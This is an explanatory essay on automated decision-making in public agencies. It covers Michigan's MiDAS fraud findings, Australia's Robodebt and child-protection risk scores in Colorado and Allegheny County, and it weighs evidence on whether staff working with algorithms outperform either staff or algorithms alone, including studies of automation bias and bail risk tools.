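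The error rate was half as high in cases that involved investigators, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so theirs may have been easier to get right. Investigators also repeated some of the software's mistakes. The court record shows that staff could make fraud findings using the same "logic trees" as the computer. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, which could make it look as if the person had worked in weeks when they had not.

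Most of the reversals involved people who had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The software often identified the overpayment correctly but, with no data on intent, wrongly classified it as deliberate.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the decisions MiDAS recommended, but the agency automated the findings. The firm had also urged it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, though that hesitation may have been protecting people.

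Outsiders did much to expose the problem. Affected workers sued, and the state agreed in a settlement to review the automated findings. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review of every case. According to the appeals court ruling in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the US Department of Labor and the state's auditor also found faults, but only after the agency switched off the automatic findings. The full count of reversals came two years after the switch-off.

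### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. Those records did not show when someone had earned the money, so the system spread it evenly across the year.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while on benefits. Her annual income would be A$26,000. The system would spread that evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in each fortnight on benefits. Unless she could disprove this, which often required payslips several years old, the government would demand money back.

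The method worked well enough for people with steady wages but failed for those with casual or interrupted work, who are especially likely to need benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026 and noted many documented deaths connected to these demands.

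Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. At that pace, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years. Robodebt began with a plan for 866,857 reviews. These figures come from the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the main automated phase calculated debts and notified people, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

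Robodebt is good evidence that one faulty rule can harm a great many people, but in this case people noticed the fault years before the scheme ended. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on it, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was also drawing public criticism. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it, but restarted it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that April that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

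Adding staff would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff handled the cases by hand, but they too relied on tax data to raise a debt when someone did not respond. Staff would have reached fewer people, which would have limited the harm, but they would have made the same mistake about each one.

### Illinois's child protection warnings

Illinois tried a predictive model in child protection. The software rated children's risk of death or serious injury over the next two years and alerted staff, who still made the decisions. In December 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the state was dropping it. The program had given more than 4,100 children a risk of at least 90 percent, and 369 of them a risk of 100 percent. It also gave little warning in high-profile cases in which children died.

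The model missed deaths and also gave hundreds of children a 100 percent probability of harm. The missed deaths alone would not show that the model was bad, since such deaths are rare and any method will miss some. But no set of administrative records could establish that harm to so many children was certain. Staff could see that the warnings were implausible. If the software had opened investigations automatically, thousands of alerts could have taken investigators away from other children before anyone intervened.

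### Could testing replace a person in every case?

Defenders of automation can reply that Michigan and Australia skipped ordinary precautions. An agency can run new software alongside its staff without acting on the results, release it first in one district, and then keep checking a random sample of its decisions. A proper investigation of 20 of Michigan's automatic fraud findings would probably have shown that about 17 were wrong. Australia's own pilots showed that most people could expect a debt by default, because only about 40 percent made contact. The department launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

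The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) broadly took this view of automated decisions. It recommended a clear way to seek review, published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It did not recommend involving a person in every decision. Michigan, by contrast, passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

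Testing works best when a fault is common, the truth is easy to establish and the agency can repair the damage. Benefit debts often meet those conditions, since an employer can confirm someone's wages and the government can return the money, though not undo the distress. Decisions to close child abuse reports are much harder to test. If one closure in 1,000 left a child in serious danger, an agency would have to check about 3,000 closures to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case. Each check would mean visiting a family, sometimes without legal grounds, and a child could suffer in the meantime.

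High overall accuracy can also hide the failures that matter. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, trained models to predict which children would return to their parents. The most accurate model built from risk assessments was right 86.4 percent of the time, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. Guessing "not going home" at random for one case in five would have caught more. The sample was small, with usable scores for 145 families.

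An agency also cannot rely on a second run of the same model to check the first. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o sort about 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. Each matched the human coders about 70 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all eight would have been wrong together on fewer than one question, but they all gave the same wrong label to 191. Newer models may make fewer errors, but different set-ups of one model can still share them.

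Agencies that buy software may struggle to learn how the vendor tested it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 forms in which vendors described their AI products to American state and local governments. The answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that officials needed, partly because vendors treated the forms as marketing. An agency without that detail would have to test the software itself.

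Monitoring at the hotline is most useful for catching sudden technical faults. When a data feed fails, the share of high scores drops the next morning, and an automatic alert can detect the drop even if nobody knows which children are in danger. Monitoring is much less useful against a bad proxy or a history of unexamined closures. Testing the model against the agency's own records will not reveal those faults, because the records contain them too. The agency would need outside evidence, such as data on hospital injuries, or visits to a random sample of the low-scoring families it could legally investigate.

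A person who reads each report can notice a new injury without waiting for an audit. But Michigan's investigators had people's cases in front of them, and the agency still reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings they had handled.

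## Whether people and algorithms together do better than either alone

The case of Michigan's investigators shows that adding a person does not guarantee a better decision. An agency choosing between staff, software and a combination needs to know how well each performs. When people and an algorithm together do better than either does alone, researchers call this complementarity.

Suppose a county can afford 30 investigations and wants to reach as many harmed children as it can. Its staff alone would reach 18, its model alone would reach 20, and staff who can see the model's scores reach 23. That is complementarity, because 23 beats both of the other numbers. If staff with the scores reached only 19, the scores would have helped them, but the county would reach one more child by letting the model decide. With V standing for the number of harmed children reached, the condition is:

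V(staff with model) > the larger of V(staff) and V(model)

Choosing between staff's list and the model's can identify more harmed children than either list alone only if each includes some that the other misses. Suppose staff's list has 18 harmed children and the model's has 20, with 14 on both. Together the lists include 24, and staff who always knew when to trust the model could reach all of them. But if the model's 20 included all 18 that staff would find, choosing between the lists could never reach more than 20. A score can also lead staff to a child on neither list by prompting them to look at something they would have skipped.

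Many evaluations compare staff who have a model's score with staff who do not. They can detect an improvement from 18 to 19, but they cannot show that the model alone would have reached 20.

### What experiments usually find

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

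This is discouraging for an agency that hopes its staff will improve on a good model. But in an experiment like Lai and Tan's, which used hotel reviews, the person and the model are given the same text, so the person has little to add. A Colorado screening team, by contrast, hears the caller's allegation, which the score doesn't include. Grimon and Mills cite the meta-analysis to make the more hopeful point that combinations work better when people know more than the algorithm about part of the task and know which part.

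### The Colorado trial

The Colorado trial tested this with 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals by hiding some families' scores from the teams handling their cases. The software randomly assigned each household the first time it appeared, and the household kept that assignment in any later referrals. Without that rule, teams would eventually have seen scores for many of the frequently reported children in the comparison group.

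Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions do not directly shape. They counted six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They put the six counts on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result into a harm index with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group without scores.

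The p-value in the last column is the chance of a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect:

| Outcome | Average without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Urgent, emergency or trauma admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Preventable emergency room visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
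| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level, including the 21 percent fall in injuries highlighted in the paper's abstract. The index combining all six is narrowly significant. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not the formula for combining them, and other reasonable formulas gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100.

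An average change of 0.05 standard deviations is small but not trivial. Children whom the county removed to foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than other children, so the change is about a ninth of that gap. Much of the benefit seems to have gone to the children in most danger. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent (p = 0.004), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They estimate that the tool saved the public far more than the roughly $280,000 it cost over two years, but that estimate relies on the unplanned comparison.

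The trial found no clear effect on how often people reported the children again or on removals, but it was too small to detect even a large change in removals. It took place in one fairly prosperous, mostly white county during the pandemic.

### How staff chose better without following the score

Teams with the scores did not investigate more families than teams without them. At every score, including high ones, the two groups screened in almost the same share of referrals.

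The teams began choosing different families to investigate. Suppose two families score 18. The caller reporting one family repeats a complaint that the agency checked last month. In the other family, the mother's violent former partner moved back in last week. A team that used to investigate the first family and now investigates the second has made a better choice, but it still investigates one of the two families with that score.

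The score estimates how much danger a child is in, but a visit is worth most where it would reduce the danger most:

benefit of a visit = harm without the visit − harm with the visit

A child can be at high risk and still gain little from another investigation. In the Colorado trial, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year. The law also ties the screening decision to the allegation, which limits how closely the screen-in rate can follow the score.

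The best evidence that teams chose better with the score comes from the children they screened out. Because the software randomly assigned families to be screened with or without the score, the two groups should have started out in equal danger, and investigators did not visit any of the screened-out children after the referral. Children screened out by teams with the score later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those screened out without it. This suggests that the score helped teams leave safer children at home, though the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Teams with the score also seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on 11 percent of those children, compared with about 6 percent when teams had no score.

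The benefit was almost entirely in complicated referrals. Grimon and Mills measured complexity in three ways: whether the team expressed uncertainty in its notes, whether the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, and whether the child had recently been in hospital for a reason that could suggest maltreatment. By each measure, the harm index fell among complicated referrals and hardly changed among the rest. When a score was available, teams also mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior".

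These findings fit the idea that the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a long history, leaving them more attention for what had changed. The researchers cannot rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded staff to think about the family's past. If so, a well-designed summary page might have done as much good as the model.

### Would the Colorado model have done better alone?

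To simulate decisions by score alone, Grimon and Mills took the children whose teams saw no score and estimated how much harm each would later have suffered if the county had investigated the top-scoring 30 percent:

| What staff did | What the model would have done | Estimate of the child's later harm under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | What actually happened |
| Closed the report | Close the report | What actually happened |
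| Investigated | Close the report | What actually happened, on the assumption that closing the report would have done no damage |
| Closed the report | Investigate | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

Nobody knows how much a visit helps, so the analysis of the trial used a wide range of values. Across the realistic ones, children came to slightly less harm with teams that had the algorithm's score than under the algorithm alone, but the difference was within the margin of error.

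The comparison favored the model because it assumed that visits help the children the model would add and do nothing for the children it would drop. A more even-handed assumption would make the model look worse. It is therefore more likely that people and the model complement each other, but the estimate for harm doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation".

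The researchers also asked whether the county should have required staff to investigate every child with a top score. Among children who scored 20 and whom staff screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not have the score, but only 0.1 above when it did. Mandatory investigations could therefore have done a lot of good before the county had the tool, but much less once teams were using it.

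#### Disparities between groups of children

Among families whose teams saw no score, Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food stamps had a higher harm index than other children. Black children did too, although that difference was not statistically significant. Showing teams the scores appeared to narrow these gaps by 55 to 82 percent, but none of the four changes is statistically significant (p-values range from 0.101 to 0.546). An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four changes together, which the researchers have since traced to an error in how their software ran the test.

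The results on investigations are more striking but rest on very few children. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children more often than others, by about 43 percentage points in the main regression. With the tool, the gap nearly vanished, but some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children in the trial, the investigation rate fell by about 13 points with the tool, which was not statistically significant.

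Relying on the model alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated on their own. This estimate is more reliable than the one for harm because it requires only the children's scores, not a guess about how much a visit helps.

### Other tests in the field

In Northampton County, the score changed decisions more obviously. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors of investigations received a score alongside the usual case records. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were later fewer new reports of maltreatment, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial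 disparities.

This is good evidence that the score helped staff, but it doesn't show whether the score would have done better alone. Fewer new reports may mean that the children were safer, or that some were in foster care, so the people who used to report them no longer saw them at home.

A trial in Douglas County, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, found that teams had slightly shorter discussions when they used the tool, with some change in how often they investigated. According to Grimon and Mills, the pandemic disrupted the trial. Teams were also assigned the tool by the day, so they could discuss a family without a score one month and with one the next. This made it harder to compare cases with and without the tool, and the trial could not detect effects on what later happened to children.

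A technical fault in a large county in the western United States made another test possible, because the computer system could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare how the two sessions changed after the tool was introduced. When teams could see scores, they screened in fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the screened-in families to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change. The effects were small and faded after the first months.

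Vaithianathan led the development of several of these tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, and a developer would not hope to publish a finding of small and fading effects. The effects may have faded because staff went back to old habits. Staff may also have applied what they learned from the scores in the morning to the afternoon sessions, which would shrink the difference between the sessions without making the tool less useful.

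The results in Northampton and Colorado probably differ partly because staff saw the score at different stages. A Colorado team needs a qualifying allegation before it can send an investigator, however high the score. A supervisor who already has an open case is freer to respond to a high score by giving the case more attention. The studies also measured different outcomes. A tool that leads staff to investigate one case instead of another can reduce hospital visits without changing the screen-in rate, the main outcome in the morning and afternoon comparison.

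Haim and Vaithianathan also summarize two earlier studies of scores that staff used after screening. One covered 121 counties and found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, but narrower racial gaps and possibly more interventions in poor families. The other found different results between counties in the same state, with more investigations of poorer families in some and smaller disparities in others.

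### Two accounts of racial disparity in Allegheny County

Allegheny County has far more Black families in its system than the Colorado trial county, so it offers a better test of racial disparities. But it introduced its tool everywhere at once, so researchers have had to compare decisions before and after August 2016.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, also calculated what would have happened if the software had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more:

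| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The score alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Staff kept the gap between Black and white children smaller than the model would have by disagreeing with the model in both directions. Against its implied advice, they screened out 22.3 percent of all Black children and 17.6 percent of all white children, and they screened in about 13 percent of all Black children and about 19 percent of all white children. The model would have produced a wider gap than staff at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

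A fault gave staff the wrong scores for some referrals until December 2017. The researchers used the corrected scores, so some of the disagreement they found was unintentional, because staff had never seen the scores they departed from.

By the model's own measure, staff using the score made the correct decision 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for the score alone. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. Under this measure, a decision to investigate counts as a mistake if the visit solved the family's problem. Staff also told the researchers that they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, which is a different question from whether the county would remove the child within two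 years.

#### Did the tool narrow the gap?

Cheng and colleagues did not credit the tool with narrowing the gap from 11.3 points to 9, because other policies had changed around the same time and the families might have differed. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, conclude that the tool did narrow the gap. They examined 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap in screen-in rates fell by 3.3 points, or about a third. For families with similar scores and similar reports, it fell by about half.

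The change was largest at the highest scores, where the software sets a default to investigate. The racial gap there fell from 9 points to 3. Staff seem to have caught more of the extra high-risk cases among white children than among Black children. The share of referrals that staff closed but that led to foster care within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for white families, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black families.

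The racial gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 points relative to abuse reports that state law required the county to investigate with or without the tool. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Rittenhouse and colleagues could not make the same comparison for screening, because staff always screened in those reports. The overall screening gap widened again in later years, but the improvement at the highest scores lasted. The paper discloses that two of the three researchers built the tool.

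The studies are not directly comparable because they used different versions of the tool. Cheng and colleagues studied the first version, which showed staff the higher of two scores. One of those scores predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction and explained why in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Rittenhouse and colleagues used scores from the third version, which they had for referrals from January 2013 onward.

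Both sets of findings can still be true. In a hypothetical group of 100 Black and 100 white families, 70 of the Black families and 50 of the white families have high scores. Before the tool, staff investigate 60 percent of the high-scoring Black families and 50 percent of the high-scoring white families. With a default in place, they investigate 70 percent of the high-scoring families in each group. They investigate 30 percent of low-scoring families both before and after.

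| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 42 + 9 = 51 | 25 + 15 = 40 | 11 |
| Staff with a default they sometimes override | 49 + 9 = 58 | 35 + 15 = 50 | 8 |
| Staff with a default they never override | 70 + 9 = 79 | 50 + 15 = 65 | 14 |
| The score alone | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The default narrows the gap because staff had been treating families with the same score differently. Relying on the score alone widens the gap because a larger share of the Black families have high scores. In this example, the default narrows the gap only as long as staff sometimes override it.

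The two papers still differ on policy. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default with limiting human bias, while Cheng and colleagues warn that even a partial default may discourage staff from disagreeing when they should. A smaller gap does not prove that decisions improved, since one group of children may be in more danger than another. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing children who were equally likely to enter foster care if left at home. The gap still fell, from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7, but foster care placement is itself an official decision that could be biased.

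### Giving staff information the model lacks

These results suggest designing such tools so that staff have relevant information the model does not use and know what the model leaves out.

The Colorado developers and the county followed this rule partly by choice. They agreed on a model that used little beyond a family's history, and they trained staff with examples of when the score should not determine the decision. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still explain that the score only summarized the past. Teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score. Grimon and Mills argue that keeping some information out of the model reminded staff that their own judgment mattered.

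Allegheny staff used the same kind of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker review a referral in which the family had the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so a visit would have served no purpose. In another referral, the software recommended closing a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The caseworker planned to screen it in because the allegation was serious and similar to one in an earlier report.

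Staff can more easily know what information a model leaves out than how it uses the information it includes. Many Allegheny staff believed the tool scored families too high for relying on public services. But according to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. Staff might still have been right about other records that poor families tend to have, such as public mental health treatment, but they had no way to check. An agency could give staff a short list of information the model doesn't use, and test their other beliefs about the model against real scores.

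No team in the Colorado trial used a broader model, so the trial does not prove that a narrow one is better. Complementarity is also the wrong thing to maximize. In the earlier example of a county with 30 investigations, the narrow model reaches 20 harmed children alone and 23 with staff. If a broader model reached 26 alone and 25 with staff, only the narrow model would be complementary. But compared with staff using the narrow model, the county would reach three more children by using the broader model alone and two more by using it with staff. An agency that wants to keep staff in the decision for legal or ethical reasons should still choose the broader model in this case. The argument for leaving information out holds only if staff respond to the broader model so badly that they reach fewer children with it than with the narrow one.

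### When the model can read the whole report

Language models weaken the case for this design rule because they can read the caller's allegation, the case notes and the family's history together. The Colorado team's main advantage over the score was hearing the allegation. Giving a capable language model the text of that allegation would remove much of the advantage.

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some of them with help from the language model GPT-4. Those with the model did about as well as those without it. GPT-4 alone, given the same text, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. These results match the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, though models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

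Unlike a written medical case, though, a hotline report often lacks the information a reader needs to reach an answer. Staff can call the caller back, ask a school what it has noticed, or send someone to look. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues saw one caseworker ask another to double-check which family members belonged on a report, and a supervisor described how staff overhear a returning caller and recognize the source of a report they are handling. Staff who gather new facts can contribute information the model lacks, even if it reads faster and more carefully. Once they type those facts into the file, the model can use them too, so the staff's advantage would come more from gathering facts than from weighing them. An AI agent that could contact schools and callers itself would narrow that advantage.

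Staff would also find it harder to know which facts the model had not taken into account. The developers of a regression can list every fact it uses, but a language model may receive the whole file and still give no weight to an important line, and its answer might not reveal this. The study of case notes at a Canadian agency found this kind of weakness in an older model.

An agency could test a language model on its own referrals without letting the model affect staff decisions. The model would record a decision on each referral, staff would decide as usual without seeing it, and researchers would later compare the disagreements with hospital records, as in Colorado. The comparison would identify harmed children whose referrals staff had screened out but the model would have sent for investigation. It would be less informative about referrals that staff investigated but the model would have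 screened out. If no harm followed, the model may have been right that the child was safe, or the investigation may have protected the child.

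## When staff follow the algorithm and when they override it

Staff who have information the model lacks still have to use it in the right cases. Appropriate reliance means following the algorithm when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An agency cannot judge this by how often staff override the algorithm.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a risk score implies a decision in each of 200 cases, and that decision is right in 160 of them and wrong in 40. Two teams each override it 48 times:

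| | Team A | Team B | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions overridden | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions followed | 12 | 32 | 40 |
| Total errors | 32 | 72 | 40 |

A team's errors are the algorithm's wrong decisions that it follows plus the right ones that it overrides. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden decisions are wrong. Each team overrides 48 decisions, of which 28 are wrong in Team A's case and only 8 in Team B's. A team that chose its 48 overrides at random would make about 69 errors, slightly fewer than Team B.

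This count treats all errors as equally bad. If an agency thinks missing a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless visit, its staff should override a low score whenever they put the chance of danger above one in five. Most of those overrides could lead to needless visits and still be justified.

Some regulators nevertheless look at how often staff agree with the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Several warn that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Team B would pass a test based on agreement rates as easily as Team A.

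### Trust, automation bias and aversion

Trust is a willingness to let the machine decide, while reliance is what people do with its output. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that the two can differ in child protection. A screener may fully believe that a score of 19 is accurate and still close the report because an investigator visited the family last week.

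Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, such as closing a worrying report because the score is low, and errors of commission, such as investigating a family because of a high score that the file contradicts. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may stop using it, even when they know it makes fewer than they do.

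Researchers have found automation bias mostly in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Screening a referral involves both kinds of judgment, since staff ask what happened to the child last night and what may happen over the next two years. One team can also make both mistakes, as Team B does when it follows most of the algorithm's wrong decisions and overrides a quarter of the right ones.

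Gaube and colleagues describe three things a person overseeing an AI system can do, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over cases the system cannot handle, as Allegheny County's screeners do for the few referrals that have too little data for a score. In error detection, the person notices a faulty output. In synergy, the person relies on the system appropriately enough that the two together outperform either alone. Staff who are good at catching faulty scores can still make decisions worse by overriding sound ones.

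### The Allegheny scoring fault

The fault that gave Allegheny staff wrong scores until December 2017 accidentally tested whether they could detect errors. Some of the software's queries for family records wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated scores from incomplete histories. Screeners saw the wrong scores, but they had heard the callers and could open the correct records themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30 percent of the rest. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right.

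*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes the fault in more detail. Of 10,946 referrals on which staff had a choice, only 22 percent had the correct score and 53 percent had one that was too low, though many of the errors were small. The software was also supposed to flag referrals with a very high predicted chance of removal, which a screener could close only with a supervisor's approval. It failed to flag 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that qualified. Staff screened in roughly 77 percent of the referrals it missed, about the same rate as for those it flagged.

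These results are encouraging, but the errors caused by the fault were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of the case, and families whose scores were too low apparently differed from the rest. Among referrals with the same correct score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. Once investigated, those families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. So staff seem to have noticed danger that even the correct score understated.

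The recalculation is another weakness because some records changed after the call, for instance when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation caused the change, the "correct" score partly reflects the decision it was used to judge. The researchers expected this to matter little. Services and reopened cases are also the agency's own decisions, so they are not independent evidence of harm. The study is good evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence that their overrides protected children.

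#### When closing a case needed approval

The fault also wrongly put the flag on 41 referrals. The follow-up found that staff screened in more of these than of similar referrals with no flag, and that investigations of the wrongly flagged referrals less often led to services or a reopened case. The error had looked harmless in the 2020 paper, which reported that staff screened in 57 percent of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases.

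Both findings could be true if staff partly resisted the false flags. A screener who doubted a flag had to persuade a supervisor to close the case but could investigate without asking anyone. The 41 referrals were too few to be sure that the flags caused needless investigations.

### The case that oversight makes bad tools acceptable

Green argues that an agency should not defend an algorithm by pointing to the person who can override it:

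1. Agencies and lawmakers accept flawed algorithms on the understanding that a person will correct them.
2. People cannot reliably tell which outputs are wrong.
3. So the flaws remain.
4. The promise of oversight still makes the tool easier to adopt, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

Much of the support for the second step comes from experiments. In 2019, Green and Yiling Chen had participants predict whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone, according to a review of courtroom studies by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. Green reports that people in such experiments are usually wrong when they depart from an algorithm. A later experiment by Green and Chen found that scores also led participants to give more weight to risk and less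 to other considerations, without realizing it.

Outside the laboratory, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, officers arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

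Like the hotel-review experiment, these studies typically give people only the facts that the algorithm has already used. Allegheny's screeners had more information, and Green acknowledges their results as an exception. Green's fourth step is harder to rebut, because even if every screener in Allegheny had caught every wrong score, the county's leaders would still have been responsible for the faulty software.

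Green also rejects the conclusion that agencies should automate, since people's bad overrides do not make an algorithm trustworthy. Green proposes that before using a tool, an agency should show that the decision suits an algorithm and that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, Green says people should make it mainly or entirely themselves, using an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and rigorous research shows a benefit. The Colorado trial is an example of such research.

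### What judges do with risk scores

American judges have used risk scores for years when deciding on bail and sentences. Judges are a useful comparison because they have plenty of authority to disagree with the scores.

#### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data from a randomized trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return to court, and in about half of the cases saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history.

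Nobody can observe how a defendant held on bail would have behaved if released. Randomly assigning which cases a judge decides with the tool partly solves this problem. Suppose that in each group of 100 defendants, the same unknown number N would behave well if released. The judge releases 60 of those N without the tool and 55 with it. That leaves N − 60 defendants needlessly held on bail without the tool and N − 55 with it, so the tool adds five needless bail decisions, whatever N is.

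The judge agreed with the tool in 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5 percent after seeing it, but made about as many mistakes either way. Relying on the tool alone would have led to more needless cash bail. By often disagreeing with the tool, the judge protected some defendants from its overly harsh recommendations, but defendants would have had much the same protection if the county had not used the tool at all. A language model available at the time also made worse decisions alone than the judge did.

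#### Good and bad overriders

The results were very different in a large American city, where *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

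To find the reason, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers collected details that the algorithm did not use, such as defendants' addresses and the circumstances of the offense. The better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The worse judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people.

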